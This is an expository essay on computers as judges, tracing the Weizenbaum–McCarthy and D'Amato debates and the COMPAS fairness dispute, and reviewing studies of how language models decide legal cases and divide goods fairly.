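People who set criminal sentences do not always follow their stated aims. A computer would at least follow its instructions the same way every time, and by the 1970s some computer scientists and lawyers were asking whether it could replace a judge. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought it should not, even if it could reach the right decisions.

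### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977) recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. Some psychiatrists hoped that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argues that people should not give computers certain tasks, including judging legal cases.

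The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding means working out what follows from given rules and data, which a program can do. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on a person's experience and values. For example, a program can look up the fine for driving 20 km/h over the limit, but somebody has to choose how severe the fines should be. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum as saying that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, because a logical process can have only one outcome. The number of possible outcomes is a poor test of judgement, because a random-number generator would give the program several without improving its judgement, and a wise judge may see only one acceptable verdict.

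Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and that some of these might be correct, but he said the decisions would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". That objection would rule out computer judges permanently. He also wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise. This second reason leaves open the possibility that a computer could be a judge if somebody learns how to make one wise.

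John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, wrote a hostile review of the book. In a draft from March of that year, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He also took the book to argue that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed out that he had written the opposite. He saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His argument was that a computer learns about the world through experiences that differ from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. A computer has no body, for example, and does not grow up in a family or fear death. (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also puts no limit on machine intelligence, but it concerns a machine's goals, not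 what it can understand.)

Weizenbaum reports in the book that McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself a monstrous obscenity. The wording of McCarthy's remark comes from Weizenbaum, and neither man mentioned judges in the replies they exchanged in April 1976. It is still a good question. A judge can tell a computer what the statute says and what the witnesses saw. She can tell it how much mercy a young offender deserves only once she has worked this out, which she may not do until a case makes her think about it. A computer could perhaps learn the answer from her later decisions, but it would then be copying values she had chosen.

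McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, denied that a difference in experience prevents understanding. His example was people who can neither see nor hear but still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that someone can miss a great deal of ordinary experience and still understand other people. But people who are deaf and blind also feel pain, depend on their families and know that they will die, so the example does not show that a computer could understand people without any of these experiences.

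McCarthy also objected to Weizenbaum's criticism of rationality. He said that if someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, we should criticise the assumptions, not rationality. An instrumentalist could agree, since she also separates the calculation from what goes into it. McCarthy observed that Weizenbaum's wish for decent housing and safe cars relied on presumptions about "the definition of social justice" as well as about technology and economics. But he did not explain how anyone would find out that a definition of social justice is wrong, as they could with a figure for the cost of a house.

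Part of Weizenbaum's case does not depend on what computers understand. He feared that patients who talked to a computer therapist would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he compared this with lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people at all, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This is a sensible way to count harms to patients, and one could also count the humiliation a defendant feels when a machine sentences him. But that would not satisfy someone who thinks sentencing him by machine is wrong whether or not he minds.

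Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructs the book's main argument roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some parts of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

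Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, replies that we sometimes want others to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. The same is true of some judgements about fairness. The flood fund arbitrator who changed her criterion when the clerk swapped two names would have judged better if she had known less about the claimants. A defender of Weizenbaum has to say which aspects of a person a judge must consider, and this is close to asking which similarities count.

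Buchanan also disliked Weizenbaum's appeal to an "inner voice" that tells us when an act is wrong. We cannot hear another person's conscience, he says, so we do not necessarily feel safer knowing that they consulted it. Buchanan thought a program becomes less dangerous if it can show how it reached its answer, and if its user understands this and is willing to override it. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about computers. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his 1972 warning that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves nobody with a basis for challenging it. Both men wanted decisions that people could question, but Buchanan noticed that a human judge who relies on unspoken wisdom can be as hard to question as a machine.

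### D'Amato's computer judge

D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted to know whether law can govern judges, or whether people only live under the rule of other people. To test this, he imagined replacing judges with a computer and asked what society would gain and lose. He began by assuming that the law is completely determinate, so that an algorithm can find the answer to even the hardest case in existing statutes, constitutions and precedents. He also assumed that the computer removes all discretion, because it always gives the same decision on the same facts.

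A jury or another fact-finder would still establish what happened. An operator would then type the facts into the computer, which would return a number between −1 and 1. The plaintiff would win if the number was positive, and the defendant if it was negative. A number near 1 would mean the law was almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, and a number near 0 would mean the case was close. The computer would calculate the number by multiple regression, a statistical method that finds how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome in thousands of earlier cases.

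The flood fund gives a very simple example. Suppose the records contain 100 earlier disputes with the same facts. Courts ordered payment in proportion to loss in 80 of them, which count as +1, and payment by need in 20, which count as −1. When all the facts are the same, the number that best fits the outcomes is their average:

(80 × 1 + 20 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.6

The computer therefore orders payment in proportion to loss. If the earlier courts had favoured need by the same margin, it would have returned −0.6 and ordered payment by need. The score measures how strongly past decisions support a criterion, not how good the criterion is.

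D'Amato asks whether "human judgment" might be just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion or bias. A judge might unconsciously favour litigants with a deferential manner, for instance, and nobody would miss that. He expected several gains from the computer:

- Lawyers on both sides could type in the same facts and get the same answer before a trial, so fewer people would go to court.
- The savings could be enormous, and he hoped that poor people would get more equal protection from the law.
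- The public might trust a computer more than judges from a privileged class, because it would ignore race, wealth and deference.

He also lists four drawbacks. Precedent would stop developing, because each new decision would only repeat the old ones. Some areas of law would become uninteresting to the people who now teach and practise them, though he does not think this matters much. Litigants might feel dehumanised. And decisions about people's substantive rights might get worse, since Weizenbaum could be right that a computer without empathy would sometimes produce bizarre results.

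For these reasons D'Amato would start with procedural questions, such as which court should hear a case or which state's law applies. He thought ordinary people would prefer a cheap, prompt answer to such questions over a right one, but would want the right one if someone were on trial for his life. He ruled out starting with criminal cases, partly because an American jury can acquit a defendant in defiance of the law and a computer could not. A higher court could review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and the legislature could change the program at any time by passing a statute. In the end he proposed combining computer and judge, and described the computer as little more than a "glorified set of law books".

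D'Amato disagrees with Weizenbaum mainly about cost. Most people could not afford a psychotherapist, so their alternative to a computer was no therapy. D'Amato compared Weizenbaum's refusal to consider this to the attitude of Marie Antoinette. The criticism is fair, but it is weaker against Weizenbaum's view of courts because, as D'Amato acknowledges, the parties do not pay the judge.

D'Amato's first assumption removes the question at issue in this dispute. Suppose one country's law requires funds to pay equal shares, and another's requires them to cover the neediest first. Both laws can be completely determinate, and a computer could apply either without discretion. But somebody had to choose equality or need before the law could be determinate, and applying the law by computer does not justify that choice.

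D'Amato's own example of a hard case is a 1965 decision by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin about a car accident in Nebraska. Everyone involved, including the insurer, was from Wisconsin. Under a long line of precedents the court should have applied Nebraska law, which would probably have prevented an injured passenger from recovering anything. The court overruled the precedents because the result would have been repugnant to Wisconsin's public policy. A computer fitted to the earlier cases would have reached the opposite decision. D'Amato admits that public policy is a matter of weight and not of fact. He proposes that the computer calculate a second number for it, which a reviewing court would treat as a suggestion, so the hardest choice between values goes back to a judge.

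Smith (1997), in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, objects that D'Amato's question only makes sense if law is fairly clear, stable and governed by rules. He compares it with the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz's hope that people would one day settle disputes by saying "let us calculate". D'Amato could answer that he had stated his assumption openly and called it bold. Smith also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients who, after damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion, could work out the best plan but could not act on it. If these patients are typical, people need emotion to act on their judgements, as Hume would have expected, but it does not follow that a computer needs emotion to return a number.

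D'Amato was too confident that a computer has no bias unless someone programs it in. Suppose judges have favoured deferential litigants for years, and former soldiers tend to be more deferential. The case records include military service but not manner. Former soldiers will have won more often, so a regression fitted to the records will favour them in the next case. D'Amato saw a similar danger in irrelevant facts, and wanted lawyers to remove facts such as the number of letters in a party's name. But the lawyers would then have to decide, case by case, which similarities between cases matter.

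### Two measures of a fair score

American courts later adopted a much narrower kind of program, which predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime but does not decide the case. One is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and judges in some places saw the score when deciding on bail or a sentence.

In May 2016 Julia Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an analysis of the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had no question about race, but ProPublica found that its errors differed between black and white defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because a given score meant much the same thing for both groups. In the table, a flag is a score of 5 or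 more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders without a flag | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe relied on the second row. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same regardless of race. ProPublica relied on the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants.

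Both sides were treating like cases alike, but Northpointe counted two people as alike if they had the same risk on the evidence, while ProPublica counted them as alike if they would go on to behave in the same way. Formal justice does not settle which definition of alike to use. Neither side had miscalculated, and more accurate figures for Broward County would not have ended the argument.

### Why the measures conflict

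Even a better score usually cannot pass both tests, and counting the people in an example shows why. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of the people the score flags reoffend, and the score misses 40 per cent of the reoffenders. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend, which is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
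|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 40% | 17% |

In group A, 300 reoffenders are flagged. They must make up 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so 500 people are flagged, and 200 of them will not reoffend. In group B, the same steps give 120 flagged people who will not reoffend, out of a larger total of 700 non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A, although the calculation treats both groups the same way.

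The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in a paper first circulated in 2016. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders with a flag is then

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4, and for group B it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* has to differ too, unless every flag is correct and *f* is 0 in both.

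One can make *f* equal for both groups by giving up something else. If group B's rate rose to 40 per cent while the score still caught 180 reoffenders, it would also flag 280 non-reoffenders. Only 180 of the 460 people flagged, or 39 per cent, would then reoffend, so a judge who detained everyone flagged would detain people in group B on much weaker grounds. One could instead lower group A's rate to 17 per cent and keep its flags 60 per cent reliable. But the score would then catch only about 129 of group A's 500 reoffenders, and some victims of the 371 it missed would presumably belong to group A too.

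Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem in 2016 for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They call a score calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.3 go on to reoffend. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate. If reoffenders score *x* on average and non-reoffenders score *y*,

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and so *y* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

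If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the score predicts everybody's behaviour perfectly. Without perfect prediction, the groups must have equal base rates. Kleinberg and his colleagues also showed that the conditions can all hold approximately only if the situation is close to one of these two cases.

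The theorems do not show that every risk score is unfair, because a measure can differ between groups when nobody has done anything wrong. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued this in 2021 with an example about coins. In a simpler version, 100 people sit in each of two rooms and each person tosses a coin. In the first room, half the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and half 10 per cent. In the second, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. Someone who knows each coin's bias predicts heads for the coins that favour heads and tails for the rest. On average, half the people in each room toss heads, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor can expect to have wrongly predicted heads for 10 per cent of those who toss tails in the first room and 40 per cent in the second. This difference is not unfair to anybody, since the predictor made the best possible prediction for each person.

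Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, though calibration may be. His argument is a good one for coins, but defendants differ because their risk can depend on how others have treated them, and a wrong prediction can put them in jail. Someone might therefore accept his conclusion about the coins and still think a county should spread the burden of its mistakes more evenly.

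The base rates may themselves be wrong, since the records show arrests or charges rather than crimes. Suppose 500 people reoffend in each group, but the police catch all of them in group A and only 300 in group B. The records will show base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, as in the table, and a score that fits the records will make group A look more dangerous. This is an epistemic mistake that better evidence could correct. But if the corrected base rates still differ, the choice between the measures remains.

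### Whether the choice is arbitrary

That choice depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. If they are only offered free job training, a needless flag does little harm, and it matters more that the score finds everyone who would benefit. If they go to jail, a needless flag is very serious. An official who used the same measure for both purposes without noticing the difference would be reasoning badly about means, whatever her final values.

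Suppose the county has settled the purpose and the facts, but its officials still find neither measure better. Kelsen would say that feeling must now decide. The American philosopher Ruth Chang has described another possibility, most fully in her 2002 paper "The Possibility of Parity". Two options are on a par if we can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good.

The two versions need not be equally good. If they were, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the version with equally reliable flags were changed to wrongly detain one fewer person in every thousand, the officials might reasonably find the choice just as hard. In that case the versions were not equally good before the change, and by assumption neither was better.

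One explanation is that one measure really is better and the officials do not know which. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone who has just tasted coffee and tea may find neither tastier, and may still find neither tastier after the coffee is slightly improved, although she knows how both taste to her. Chang's reply works less well for fairness, where people are often unsure what they think and a new argument can change their minds. John Broome's explanation is instead that "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate which option is better.

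Chang also argues that the options are not incomparable. She imagines a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If we make him more creative in tiny steps, he eventually equals Michelangelo. No tiny step could turn two artists we can compare into two we cannot, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Critics note that the same kind of argument would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap, which is false. Chang thinks her argument is different because it concerns whether a comparison is possible at all, not where to draw a vague line. Her argument may not prove that parity exists, but parity describes many difficult choices better than equality does.

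If the measures are on a par, the county can give different reasons for each, so its choice is not arbitrary in the way that picking between two identical tins of soup is. Chang thinks that people facing such a choice can commit themselves to one option, and that the commitment gives them a further reason for it. This is plausible for someone choosing a career, but it is less clear why a defendant should accept officials' commitment to one measure when he would have gone free under the other. The officials would at least owe him the same measure they apply to everyone else.

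Commitment can also protect the county from a series of changes that leaves it worse off. Suppose the county starts with the slightly improved version of equally reliable flags, switches to equal error rates, and later switches to the original version of equally reliable flags. It considers equal error rates on a par with both versions, so each switch looks acceptable, but it ends up wrongly detaining one more person per thousand than when it began. This resembles the money pump for the arbitrator with cyclic preferences, except that the county's ranking has a gap rather than a cycle. The county can avoid the loss by sticking to its choice or by remembering what it has already turned down.

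The flood fund's criteria may also be on a par. An arbitrator who chose need and one who chose proportion would then both have good reasons, and neither would be mistaken. There could still be good reasons against giving the whole fund to Ana. This would explain why sensible people can rule out so much by arguing about fairness and still disagree. Kelsen overlooked this possibility because he expected reason either to prove a complete ranking or to be no help at all. But this does not refute someone who doubts that reason can assess final values at all, since Chang assumes that there are reasons on each side to compare.

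### Risk scores in use

Computers have not made prediction as certain as D'Amato expected them to make law. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of Broward County defendants to people recruited online. By majority vote, groups of these people predicted reoffending correctly in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. So a complicated score may be little more accurate than a simple one, which is much easier to question.

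Combining computers with judges has also turned out differently than supporters hoped. In a 2024 study, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for some felony sentences. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This was a mistake if the judges were trying only to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame for what they do. The judges may have understood the predictions and also cared about blame, which the score did not measure.

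Courts and prisons were still using risk scores in 2025. The United States federal prison system uses one called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can earn earlier release. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, even though Northpointe kept its formula secret, but ruled that the score must not determine the sentence and that judges must be warned about its limits. Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited using artificial intelligence to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. It still permits systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Neither rule specifies whether a score should have equally reliable flags or equal error rates, so whoever designs or buys one still has to choose between them.

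## How language models judge cases and divide goods

A risk score estimates one probability and leaves the rest of the case to a judge. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can read the whole case file and write a verdict with reasons. It can also divide goods among people who describe their claims in ordinary words. It can do both without a stated fairness criterion, so researchers have to infer from its answers which criterion it applies, if any.

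### Precedent and sympathy

D'Amato could only imagine a computer judge, but Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested a real program, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it an experiment that 31 American federal judges had already taken part in. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The appeal had four versions, because the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or did not, and the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically.

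This design separates the influence of precedent from that of sympathy. A judge who follows precedent upholds the decision if it agrees with precedent and overturns it otherwise, whoever the defendant is, while a judge moved by sympathy treats the two defendants differently even when the law is the same. Sympathy influenced the federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o but sympathy did not, and the same had been true of law students who took the test. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to try to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but failed. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules alone.

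OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but a follow-up with 61 federal judges and the newer GPT-5, which has also been superseded, had a similar result. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger is hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each side was, and whether the law was a rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied, and their decisions were inconsistent and sometimes contained errors of fact or law. D'Amato had proposed starting with this kind of question. The perfect score is more impressive for rules than for standards, because "Apply the law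 of the place where the accident happened" has one right answer, while lawyers can reasonably disagree about which state has the closest connection to a case.

If justice in court means applying known rules equally to everyone, the models did better than the judges, because a likeable defendant has no claim to a better result than a dislikeable one whose case is legally the same. But if justice means giving people what they are due, a rule can be unjust in a case its makers did not foresee, and a formalist will apply it anyway. Whether the judges' sympathy was a fault depends on what prompted it. A judge who is lenient because a defendant is remorseful may be judging what he deserves by a standard the law leaves out, but a judge who is lenient because he has a pleasant face is probably breaking a principle she accepts herself.

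In a lecture in April 2026, Posner suggested that the models' formalism may be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. He pointed out that models learn law from published opinions, which contain the official reasons for a decision but not everything that influenced the judge. This would also explain the students' formalism, since they read the same opinions. If he is right, the models' formalism comes from how judges write and is not evidence that rules matter more than mercy.

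### Verdicts that depend on the instructions

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) give a reason to doubt that models have any settled preference for rules. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models. They became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

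In a case like Weber's, where a hungry man has signed away a year's wages, a model that behaved this way would enforce the contract under one instruction and ignore it under the other. Ignoring it may also be unjust, because other people rely on signed contracts and have some claim to do so. The human participants chose between law and justice case by case, but with such a model, whoever writes the instruction makes that choice.

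Katz and Zamir also found that the models' answers varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentencing. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and the paper concludes that the models must be closer to any plausible correct sentence. This does not follow. Suppose three judges impose 2, 4 and 9 years. Their average is 5 years, and their sentences differ from it by a mean of 2.7. A model that says 7 differs from it by only 2. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the judges are wrong by 3 years on average and the model by 5. Closeness to the average shows that a model's sentences are typical, and if judges are generally too harsh, typical sentences are too harsh as well.

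Models are less detached when researchers ask them to be jurors. The psychologist Pekka Santtila and his colleagues gave sexual assault cases to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three older models named in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that the models returned guilty verdicts in 21 per cent of cases and people in 49 per cent. This difference need not mean that either group misread the evidence. Suppose a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is *w* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and *p* is the probability of guilt. Convicting risks a loss of (1 − *p*) × *w*, and acquitting risks a loss of *p*, so she should convict when

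*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If *w* is 4, the threshold is 80 per cent, and if *w* is 9, it is 90 per cent. Two jurors who weigh the two mistakes this differently will reach different verdicts even if they agree that a man is 85 per cent likely to be guilty.

Other findings from the same study look more like errors. Both the models and the people were biased against White defendants, partly because the charge fitted a stereotype about race and crime. A stereotype is poor evidence about one defendant, so relying on it is an error in weighing evidence. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the victim had reported the crime quickly, which made little difference to people's judgements. This is harder to criticise, because an early report may rest on a fresher memory.

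*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes simulated jurors with different profiles who read emotional statements by defendants. Their first impressions tended to persist, a statement could help or harm the defendant, and ideology or affinity with the defendant often drove the decision. The simulation left out cross-examination and discussion among the jurors, so it only loosely resembles a real trial. But together with the experiments on judges, it suggests that a model's response to sympathy depends a good deal on the role it is given.

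### Sharing a pirate's treasure

The models in the legal experiments had a rule to apply or ignore, but Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, studied which divisions models accept without one. They asked each model the questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study, in the same order, and collected about 1,500 answers per model. In each question four people share ten items, and one of them judges their own share.

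In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, which she values at $73. Suppose that another pirate gets the diamond, the radio and a stone bust, which the first pirate values at $101. The first pirate's share then meets some of the usual criteria for fairness but not others.

| Criterion | What it requires | The pirate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | She values nobody else's share above her own | Fails: 73 is less than 101 |
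| Proportionality | She gets at least a quarter of the total value | Passes: a quarter is 59 |
| Envy-freeness up to one item | Removing one item from any share she envies would end the envy | Passes: without the diamond, the other share is worth 63 |
| Maximin share | She gets at least what she could guarantee by making four lots and taking the worst | Passes: the best she could guarantee is 55 |

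When the value of a share is the sum of the values of the goods in it, an envy-free division is always proportional, because a share that is at least as good as every other must be at least as good as the average. The weaker criteria exist because stricter ones are often impossible to meet. If two pirates both want a single diamond, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other.

Models and people ranked the criteria similarly, but the models demanded more. People accepted a share that met only one of the weaker criteria about half the time, while the advanced reasoning models almost never did. Those models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, gave the same answer as the person it was paired with 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. More capable models were therefore not reliably closer to people.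 (No model could have matched everyone, since people given the same question often disagreed.)

In one version, participants could also see what the shares were worth to the other pirates, and could swap. When a swap left neither side worse off, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80 per cent of the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, though a substantial fraction of people did. Some of those people may have misread the numbers, but Han and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with concern for others.

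The experiment tests the flood fund only imperfectly, because the judge has a stake and the criteria leave out need, merit and equality of satisfaction. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a division equitable if everyone values their own share equally, and reports that in several studies equitability predicted what people found fair, often better than envy-freeness did. Suppose Ana values a sofa at 6 and a lamp at 4, and Ben values the sofa at 4 and the lamp at 6. If Ana gets the lamp and Ben the sofa, the division is equitable, since each has something they value at 4, but each envies the other. If Ana instead valued the sofa at 9 and the lamp at 1, giving her the sofa and Ben the lamp would cause no envy, but she would have 9 and he would have 6. Noticing this inequality requires comparing Ana's satisfaction with Ben's, which Harsanyi thought we could do. Checking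 for envy never requires that comparison.

### Changes of order and wording

A verdict should not depend on the order in which someone reads the evidence. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether order affected the judgements of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. Each model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials, which presented the two parts in one order or the other.

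The laws of probability explain why the order should not matter. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first. The first part is four times as likely to arise if the defendant is guilty, and the second is half as likely. The odds of guilt are then

1 × 4 × ½ = 2

or two to one, and 1 × ½ × 4 gives the same answer. Halfway through, a reader could reasonably think guilt either 80 or 33 per cent likely, but she should end at 67 per cent either way.

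Both models instead gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had shown the same tendency in an earlier experiment. Asking GPT-4o for a provisional rating halfway through also raised its final rating, whichever part came first. Bessis and colleagues then tried three sets of instructions meant to reduce these effects. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased it by 0.39 points. These effects are epistemic faults on any view of justice.

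Changes of wording are harder to interpret. In Han and colleagues' experiment, people called their share acceptable 73 per cent of the time, but kept it only 31 per cent of the time when they could swap it for another. The figures for GPT-5.6-Terra were 30 and 26 per cent. People's answers were not incoherent, since one can find a share acceptable and still prefer a better one. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair", which has a different meaning, also lowered approval across the models, though less in the advanced ones.

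Han and colleagues also used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When a model was shown only its own share, its reasoning was mostly about whether that share was proportional. When it was asked whether to swap, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When it was shown everyone's values and asked whether its share was acceptable, its reasoning was mostly about envy. One could defend some of this as a single policy of checking for envy when the information allows it and for proportionality otherwise. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answers, as Posner warns about the reasons models give for legal decisions.

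A strict criterion can also lead to instrumental mistakes. Suppose the two pirates who want the diamond each send a model to negotiate, and each pirate would rather lose the diamond in a coin toss than reach no agreement. A model that insists on an envy-free division will block the deal. If its task was to get its pirate the best available result, it has chosen a poor means, even if its criterion is fair.

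Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices formed cycles. Larger models had fewer cycles, and a utility function fitted their choices better. But the function fitted to GPT-4o assigned different values to human lives depending on the person's country, so consistency does not guarantee justice in a model either. If the same model also affirmed that all lives count equally, that statement would contradict its choices.

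### Where a model's criterion comes from

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can affect its verdicts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text. If writers mostly use "fair" to describe equal shares, the model will tend to do so too. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) points out that such a collection is not a democratic sample, because literate, affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents, and much of the material is in English.

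The developer may next ask people to compare pairs of answers. A common method gives each answer a score *s*, chosen so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an equal division of the flood fund and 40 per cent prefer division by loss. The odds in favour of equality are then 1.5, and e^(*s*A − *s*B) is also 1.5. The developer trains the model to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best result under this limit is

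new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker limit. If the model originally recommended the two divisions equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model now recommends equality 98 per cent of the time, although two raters in five disagreed. Real training only approximates this, but it shows how a modest majority can become an almost uniform verdict. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Phi-4 directly on people's answers, since it improved mainly by copying the most common one.

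The ratings also omit the raters' reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) objects that a ranking cannot show whether a preference comes from a considered value, an impulse or social pressure. One rater may prefer equal shares because she thinks all the claimants have equal standing, and another because the arithmetic is easier to check, but their preferences are recorded identically.

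Some developers therefore also write down principles and train the model to criticise and revise its answers against them. This makes part of the choice public. But Edelman and colleagues argue that plain text has no structure to ensure sound reasoning about values, so developers must keep patching vague principles as they fail in new situations. Kelsen had made much the same complaint about the golden rule. A principle such as "treat people fairly" does not settle whether the model should pay Ana or Cleo. If the developer adds "cover the greatest need first", it has chosen a criterion. If it adds nothing, the pretraining text, the raters and the wording of the question will determine which of them the model favours, perhaps without anyone at the company having considered such a case.

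### The view from everywhere

Neuman thinks this mixture of sources could be an advantage. A wealthy person who imagines being behind Rawls's veil of ignorance has still lived a wealthy person's life. A language model has no class, family or nationality of its own, and it has learned from text by and about many kinds of people. Neuman suggests it might offer a "view from everywhere" rather than a view from nowhere. He remarks that even twenty trillion words of text "cannot turn an 'is' into an 'ought'", and he does not claim that such a view would be correct.

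He gives four explanations for why a model's answers might look impartial:

- The model may really reason as Rawls recommends, by ignoring identity, protecting basic liberties and attending to the worst off.
- It may average the positions in its training text.
- It may repeat the outlook of the institutions that dominate that text, such as universities, courts and newspapers.
- Its later training may have rewarded the language of fairness and inclusion.

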